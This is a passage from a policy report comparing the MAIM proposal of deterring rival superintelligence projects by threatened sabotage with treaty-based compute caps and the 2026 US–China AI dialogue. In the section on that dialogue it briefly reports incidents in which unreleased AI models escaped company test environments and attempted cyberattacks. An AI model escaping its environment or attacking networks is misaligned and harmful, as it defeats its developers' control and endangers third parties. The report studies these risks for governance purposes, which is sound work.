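A treaty can also come before the threat. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development, whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. David Abecassis describes this proposal at the start of MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The agreement would establish which data centres are rogue before anyone threatened them, whereas under MAIM the threat would have to work for years without such a rule.

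Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on earlier work by Michael Mazarr, one of MAIM's critics at RAND. The table gives each condition and the main difficulty in meeting it under MAIM. The last column, on what a treaty with a compute cap would change, is this report's inference, not his.

| Condition | Difficulty under MAIM | What a treaty with a compute cap would change |
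|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Ordinary progress could lead gradually to superintelligence | The cap covers every large training run, but better algorithms weaken it |
| The deterring state can monitor the red line | Automated research is hard to recognise from abroad | Inspectors can count chips and FLOP, if they know of every site |
| It can communicate the red line clearly | "Destabilising" has no precise meaning | The treaty states a number |
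| It can credibly carry out the threat | Sabotage may only delay a project | Little, although members could add sanctions |
| It is credibly willing to do so | An attack could start a war | A finding of violation makes an attack easier to justify but no safer |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | The gain might be lasting dominance | Shared benefits could make compliance worth more |
| The deterred state responds to costs and benefits | Fear could lead its leaders to gamble | Very little |

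A treaty would therefore help mostly with the first three conditions, which concern the red line, and would leave the threat itself about as strong as before. On this reading, a treaty would support deterrence more than deterrence would help produce a treaty.

Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's biggest weakness. Even developers can't reliably predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. They can also improve a finished model with further training and tools, so a test during development may miss what it can do later. A state could also advance in steps so small that no single one justifies a response, a tactic known as salami slicing. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, facing the observation problems Arnold describes in AI Frontiers.

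Abecassis also argues that the claim that threats give states leverage to demand inspections is circular. A government can't credibly threaten to respond when its rival crosses a red line unless it can detect the crossing. To do that it needs inspections, which it would get only if the threat had already worked. He writes that the way out would be to threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as harmless AI projects or targets outside AI. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. He adds that any transparency gained by such coercion would need very close scrutiny before anyone could trust it.

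Hendrycks and Khoja don't address the circularity directly, but they partly answer it by suggesting that states can start with espionage. Spies may learn enough to justify a demand for inspection even if they can't determine what a project is for. A government could also threaten sabotage in response to something it can see without inspectors, such as a refusal to admit them.

However, a threat triggered by refusal would endanger states that refuse for honest reasons, as Britain did between the wars. It would also come close to the broad coercion that Abecassis warns about. Such a threat may have worked on Iraq in 2002, but neither the United States nor China could put the other in Iraq's position.

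### Disputes over coercion, reliability and attribution

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response to the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter and call it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics mistake self-defence for aggression, because the state bidding for total dominance is the one coercing others. Their answer is reasonable if both sides agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Without an agreed rule, each government would decide this for itself, and its rival could sincerely regard the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

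The three RAND researchers also feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr repeats this warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to block the attack meant to stop it. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would clearly justify an attack.

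The sabotage Hendrycks and Khoja describe would not require hitting hundreds of sites. They think that most AI laboratories have very weak security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Mazarr's expectation of gradual progress is a harder objection to answer. If progress is gradual, rivals have less reason to panic, but they also have no obvious point at which to use the threat.

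In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming and usually knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to retaliate. None of this is reliably true of AI sabotage. Developers can rebuild data centres or move their training elsewhere, and an attacker can disguise a cyberattack as someone else's. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds and doesn't need retaliation. They add that the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer even if nobody can identify the saboteur.

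That reply may be enough for deterrence, but it makes a treaty harder to reach. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use early sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer whose training run fails mysteriously may blame a software fault or the wrong country, and would not know whom to negotiate with. If the saboteur admits what it did, the message is clear, but the victim can retaliate.

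Wildeford and Delaney think that fear of retaliation might prevent the sabotage. They point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration's nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of warning to show that vague threats can deter. If such a warning helps deter China from attacking the American power grid, it may also deter China from sabotaging an American attempt to build superintelligence.

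Domestic politics could also make a deal harder. Wildeford and Delaney expect that if an American president negotiated under a Chinese threat, opponents would call the president weak and say he or she was giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests in his later review that the president could avoid this by presenting a slowdown as a response to American safety concerns. That would be easier before an attack than after one.

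### How likely a slowdown is, and how long it might last

Delaney puts numbers on one version of the argument, in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a superintelligent United States to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war:

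0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

He calls this a 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI by at least six months. But by his definitions, the first two steps are enough to cause that delay, and their combined chance is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is better read as the chance that the United States also gives way, which matters more for a treaty. He writes that even then, whether the regime lasts "depends crucially on verification". If there were a 50 per cent chance that good enough verification would be ready, the chance of a lasting slowdown by this route would be about one in eight.

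These are one analyst's judgements, and readers who commented on Delaney's review reached quite different ones. One put the chance at about 60 per cent if mild sabotage was enough, but 17 per cent if it took extreme attacks. Another was much more sceptical that China's leaders would believe in the danger.

The first reader also describes how deterrence could end without a treaty. The two countries would sabotage each other at a low level for a few years, delaying superintelligence slightly, until training became cheap enough for one of them to finish a project in secret.

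Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more open to deterrence than most critics. They argue that racing is against every country's interest and that carefully designed deterrence might be a better alternative, but they can't say whether racing or deterrence carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They think deterrence would only be temporary, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If AI also helped laboratories defend their networks, missiles could become a rival's only effective threat. The rival might then fire on the wrong data centre, perhaps because the other side had started hiding its work.

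Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a danger that most of the debate leaves out, which is that countries that build AI to prevail over a powerful rival may make the AI more inclined to seek power, and so harder to control. They are unsure how large this effect would be, since countries would train AI to favour their own interests in any case. Deterrence would also allow more time for safety research.

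They consider international cooperation essential, and two of their payoff tables help show how much enforcement an agreement would need. The first represents the view of people who favour racing. A country that races alone gets 4, two countries that both hold back get 3 each, two that both race get 2 each, and a country left behind gets 0. In Gan's model, cheating that is discovered in time leads both countries to race. If that happens with probability *q*, cheating under these payoffs yields 4 − 2*q* on average, which is no better than the 3 from holding back once *q* reaches one half.

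In the other table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that winning the race would bring less power. A country that races alone gets 3, the same as for shared restraint, and two that both race get 1 each. Cheating is worth 3 − 2*q*, so any chance of discovery makes it worse than restraint. They warn that only the order of the numbers means much, so the threshold of one half is an illustration.

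The comparison still shows why it matters what people think the winner of an AI race would gain. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world, as MAIM's supporters fear, has good reason to want strong enforcement, while someone who doubts this could rely mostly on verification and would have less reason to accept the danger of a standing threat of sabotage.

### Four ways the threat could get in the way

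A threat of sabotage would block a treaty if it changed what countries build, or how they watch each other, in ways that were hard to reverse. It could also fail to lead to a treaty without blocking one.

Several of the sources argue that countries might scatter or hide whatever they expect a rival to attack, and some recommend doing so. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects and makes their progress difficult to judge. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain from striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a more resilient AI sector, so two of the three RAND critics now recommend measures of this kind. The UAE is considering dispersed and underground sites after Iran's drone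 strikes.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protection diverts money from research. This is a strong objection to moving everything underground, but a smaller backup would cost much less. Inspectors can still count the chips in a hardened building, so dispersal is a greater problem for a treaty than hardening. If Tavland moved its 50,000 declared chips into 25 warehouses, each would be smaller than the sites that satellites reliably find. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that rivals might agree to keep their compute centralised. They would need to agree before either side scattered its chips, because afterwards neither could be sure that the other had brought them all back.

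Intelligence agencies could also end up controlling the monitoring. This is an inference, based partly on Hendrycks and Khoja's statement that these agencies already have a mandate to spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them. An agency that had broken into a rival's network could lose its access by revealing what it had seen there, and it would also want to keep that access for sabotage. It would therefore have good reason to withhold the evidence that a treaty commission needed, much as Washington controlled which Iraqi intercepts UNSCOM received.

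SALT I shows that this need not happen with every method. Intelligence agencies ran the satellites, yet both governments used the findings to raise questions in Geneva. A satellite keeps working after the other side learns what it can see, whereas a security flaw often becomes useless once the other side finds it. Agencies could therefore share satellite evidence with a treaty body more easily than anything they learned by hacking.

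If attacks on AI sites came to seem normal, that could block a treaty, because a government that had put up with years of sabotage would be reluctant to give the saboteur a register of its chips. None of the sources makes this argument, but they agree that attitudes would have to change for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage in self-defence to become more accepted. Delaney observes that cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, while missile strikes on civilian AI projects are not.

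Tabletop games offer a little evidence of what regular sabotage might look like. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis reports on two games in which players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he calls this a limited sample. Real governments could settle into the same pattern, with neither hurt badly enough to negotiate.

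A change in attitudes could also help a treaty, if countries came to accept force only against a project that broke an agreed limit, as the draft treaty intends. But they would agree on this more easily before either side got used to acting on its own suspicions.

The last mechanism follows from the Tavland example, though none of these sources argues it directly. A treaty official who took over the defence official's files would find little about small sites and no continuous record of where the chips had been, and the missing information can be very hard to recover later.

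This would probably delay a treaty more than prevent one. Inspectors can still check a new declaration against old intelligence, as UNSCOM did when it used aerial photographs to check Iraq's account of hiding missile parts. The greater danger is that negotiators trust the old intelligence too much and agree to a cap that nobody can verify.

Of the four mechanisms, dispersal has the most support in the sources and would do the most lasting damage. Governments could reassign monitoring to another agency or stop sabotaging each other, but chips hidden for years would be hard to find.

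### What the change would require

Each of these problems suggests a condition that a treaty that developed from deterrence would have to meet. No source lists all of these conditions, so most of what follows is inference.

Declaring a site would have to make it safer from attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, although he thinks they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. An unconditional promise would also end MAIM, whereas a conditional one, of the kind the Iranian case suggested, would protect only declared sites that stayed within the agreed limits. It would have to cover cyberattacks and covert sabotage, not just bombing, because MAIM's supporters expect them to come first.

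Before revealing a site, the owner would want the rival to promise not to attack it, but the rival would want to inspect the site before making that promise. The two sides could start with one data centre each and add others if nothing went wrong, so that an early betrayal would do little harm.

Inspectors would have to keep their data from people who plan attacks. UNMOVIC tried to do this by not trading inspection information for intelligence, but governments that distrusted its conclusions ignored them. One compromise would be to give both governments the chip counts and verdicts but keep floor plans and staff lists in a store that neither could open alone. Both sides would still know where the sites are, which is another reason the promise not to attack would have to come first.

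Monitoring would also have to extend from sites worth disabling to every site that could break the cap. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article already suggests that states reveal how much compute they have, where it is and what it is doing, which is very close to the treaty official's list. By then, some governments would have hidden some of their clusters to protect them from sabotage, so they would need a period to declare those clusters without punishment. A government would keep a cluster hidden if admitting to it counted as proof of a bid for dominance.

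Finally, the two sides would need a procedure for deciding whether someone had broken the rules. MAIM puts governments under pressure to act before a dangerous project is finished, and an investigation takes time. The accused country could switch off the disputed cluster while inspectors investigated, as the draft treaty already requires when they can't tell what chips are doing. A data centre would lose about 3 per cent of its yearly computing in a ten-day stop, much less than if the building were wrecked. A rival could abuse this by complaining repeatedly. Twenty stops a year, matching the draft's limit on challenge inspections, would shut a site for more than half the year, so the limit on stops would have to be much lower.

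Each of the two powers would still have to judge the other for itself, as under the draft treaty. But it would have better evidence than a spy could supply, and the project would be switched off while that power decided.

### Red lines at chip factories and large clusters

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis suggests moving the red line much earlier, so that states deter the making of advanced chips, or the concentration of chips in large data centres, instead of waiting for a rival to automate its research. This would prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, and he accepts that it would delay some of the benefits.

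With this kind of red line, the defence official and the treaty official would need nearly the same information, though only the defence official would need to know where a factory was vulnerable. Both would look for a small number of chip factories and for clusters above an agreed size. Neither would need to know what a model was for, because running a banned factory or building a banned cluster would itself be the violation. They would also have more warning, because a country that crossed the line would still have to make or assemble the chips and then train something dangerous.

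The early red line also has gaps. It would not remove the millions of advanced AI chips that already exist, and better algorithms would keep making them more useful. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, the rate in Gan's model, and algorithms improve threefold a year. AI developers' effective computing power then rises 12-fold a year and reaches a thousand times its starting level in 2.8 years. If chip production stopped but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, this would take 6.3 years. Stopping the factories would therefore delay this by about three and a half years, but it would still be necessary to monitor the existing chips or restrict research.

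Threatening force over a chip factory would also be harder. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors, so a Chinese threat to destroy its factories would be a threat to start the war over Taiwan that both powers have long tried to deter. Such factories also supply chips for ordinary purposes, and an attack on one would come before anyone had begun training a dangerous model, so it would look less like self-defence. An attack would be much easier to justify if the owner had already promised in a treaty not to run the factory.

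## The 2026 US–China AI dialogue and other routes that do not rest on sabotage

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Neither government threatened an attack or accepted a limit. A defence official would learn almost nothing from the agreement about where to strike, and it would not help a treaty official check whether a cap was being kept. Researchers have proposed other ways to make an AI race less dangerous without sabotage, and some of them need much more information than the agreement would provide.

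### What the two governments agreed

The two governments' accounts of the dialogue are nearly identical. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that the dialogue is for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, and that the next exchange would take place in November 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), gives the date as "by November". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This difference over wording does no harm while the two sides are just exchanging views, but a treaty would need terms that both understood in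 the same way.

The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither government promised to declare its data centres, chips or training runs, and neither can check the other's reports or penalise it for staying silent. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

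*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) refers to several recent incidents in which unreleased AI models escaped from test environments inside AI companies and attempted cyberattacks. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake the attack for a government operation, and a prompt call from Washington through the channel could prevent retaliation.

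Under MAIM, a government would have a reason not to make that call. Suppose its rival thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a project is a bid for dominance, and would attack if its estimate rose above 5 per cent. If escapes are three times as likely in such a project as in an ordinary one, an honest report of an escape would raise the estimate to almost 6 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a warning channel should work better between countries that are not threatening to attack each other's AI projects.

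### The November meeting in Shenzhen

The Korea Times took the November exchange to be the next meeting between Trump and Xi, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

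Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person taking part (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi spoke more generally, calling for closer coordination against safety risks and saying that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

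The leaders therefore had some kind of exchange, but none of these accounts describes a separate session of the dialogue, any sharing of test methods or a working incident channel. The one specific result concerns how armed forces use AI and does not restrict its development. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to examine software and procedures inside a rival's command posts.

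American and Chinese officials held earlier talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University finds it remarkable that the two countries then went more than two years without official AI talks, and argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) for practical cooperation alongside competition. The new dialogue has no treaty behind it, unlike the commission that handled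 complaints under SALT I.

### A confidence-building measure

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks, Erica Lonergan (2026) classes the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and non-binding. These aim to make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that they are less likely to escalate by accident. Lonergan thinks it is a mistake to judge the agreement as arms control, since it does not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

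She sees some shared interest in this. Both governments worry about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2021 China warned in an official paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. China's leaders also see AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the party. Given what happened in Iraq, that is a reason to expect them to be wary of any measure that lets foreigners see how they protect themselves.

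Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance but expects AI to bring new difficulties. The superpowers set up a direct communications link in 1963, after messages had moved dangerously slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. In May 1972, the day before they signed SALT I, they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships. Neither measure limited any weapons. A promise to announce missile launches outlasted the inspections under New START.

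In each of these cases, the other side could usually see the event for itself. Both crews witness a near-collision, and satellites can detect a missile launch, so the other side would soon discover a false report. An AI model that escapes inside a company's own network may leave no trace that a foreign government can find. The channel therefore depends on whether companies tell their government and whether each government is willing to report. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the FRONTIER Act, an American bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

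The two governments could reasonably start the dialogue with incidents that cross a border, because the affected country may notice those anyway. Questions about the location of data centres or the progress of particular projects would look like spying, so the governments could leave them until the dialogue had proved useful.

### Mazarr's restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Alongside the mutual promise not to attack AI programmes, the United States would gather as much intelligence as possible on AI in China and elsewhere, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its AI sector and wider society against attack and misuse.

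He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when, in his view, peace held because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. Under MAIM, he argues, both sides would constantly threaten to strike first. He thinks a protected AI sector and several ways to retaliate would deter a first strike, as missile submarines did for the superpowers.

The plan depends on his forecast that progress will be gradual and uneven, with no single advance leaving a country helpless. He sees no sign so far that either government fears such an advance. However, Fist and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, although they are less sure how much this automation would speed up AI progress.

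Mazarr's plan also depends on what each country can learn about the other. China would need American promises and some evidence of restraint, and American intelligence agencies would need detailed knowledge of China's programme. But if China, like the United States, followed his advice to hide and disperse AI infrastructure, each country would be concealing much of what the other wanted to know.

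A supporter of MAIM would object that a resilient project is harder to stop. Suppose Tavland divides its 50,000 declared chips equally among five sites, and a saboteur has an 80 per cent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The saboteur's chance of stopping all the work falls from 80 per cent with one site to 33 per cent with five. A single surviving site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days, compared with 58 days for all five together. Mazarr would probably count this resilience as a gain, because a rival with less hope of success has less reason to attack. But if the project really were a bid for lasting dominance, the rival might have no way to stop it except sabotage.

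Resilience of this kind need not prevent a later cap, although hiding the sites would undermine one. Each of the five sites would draw 14 MW, enough for satellites to find it, and inspectors could count the chips in all of them.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller share Mazarr's interest in resilience, but they also want the United States to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. Their strategy is meant to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep American leaders' options open, not to win the race to AGI or restrict its pace.

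In the earlier calculation, the probability at which an attack becomes worthwhile depends on how much a government would lose if its rival's bid for dominance succeeded. Being able to counter the rival's new weapons reduces that loss. If the loss fell from twenty times to four times what the government would lose by attacking, the threshold would rise from 5 to 25 per cent, so the government could tolerate much more uncertainty about what the rival's data centres were doing.

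The United States would still need to know which weapons the rival was developing, but that is ordinary military intelligence. The rival would need to believe that an attack on the American AI sector would fail. Washington could demonstrate this in general terms without revealing where every backup is.

The strategy's weakness is that a counter may not exist. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about how fast new weapons could appear, the loss would stay as high as before. Better defences would also do little if a developer lost control of a superintelligence, the danger that motivates the draft treaty.

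### Pressure on chips in place of sabotage

Goldstein and Salib argue that China will reject any deal to pace AI development that would keep it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual deal. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests a bargain in which Washington would refrain from throttling if both countries slowed down. The obvious tool is controls on advanced chips, which Washington already uses. A mistaken chip restriction is also much easier to reverse than a mistaken attack on a data centre.

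On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent remotely. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, said it was very important for China to stop the spiral of new controls. That suggests the pressure has some effect. But Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, Washington has leverage now but will lose it as Chinese factories improve.

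China can also apply pressure. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end later in November.

The strongest objection is that China may not believe Washington would relax the pressure once China agreed to a deal. Without that belief, a threat to throttle cannot bring about a deal. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Fist and colleagues recommend extending that lead, partly to increase American leverage in negotiations. A Chinese negotiator could conclude that the United States wants to slow the race and stay ahead permanently, a deal that Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse.

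### Records that a later cap could use

Of these approaches, chip controls would produce the most useful records for a treaty official. To enforce them, the US government has to know where advanced chips are and who is renting them. But only the US gets this information, and the controls give Chinese companies a reason to use smuggled or domestic chips, which foreign inspectors would find hardest to count. A treaty would therefore need a new register that both countries could check.

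The intelligence Mazarr wants would also have gaps, because an agency could watch the projects that seemed most advanced and overlook small clusters. The Rideout strategy depends even less on counting chips, since it would protect the United States without identifying every site.

The September agreement produces no such records yet, but it gives the two governments a place to agree on some. They could start with the confidential yearly reports in the draft treaty's gradual route. Even the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would help, because the two sides could begin to agree on which abilities are dangerous. The joint tests that Daley proposes would not require either government to declare a data centre. Fist and colleagues also recommend developing verification technology now, although they are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm.

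An inspection body modelled on the IAEA would collect far more information. It could check declarations before anyone agreed on a cap, much as inspectors measured Iran's uranium without the power to limit it. Vaynman and Volpe object that inspectors of general-purpose AI would have to see too much, and the bombing of Iran's declared sites gives governments another reason to refuse inspection. Kratsios's warning against global governance suggests Washington is not ready to discuss such a body.
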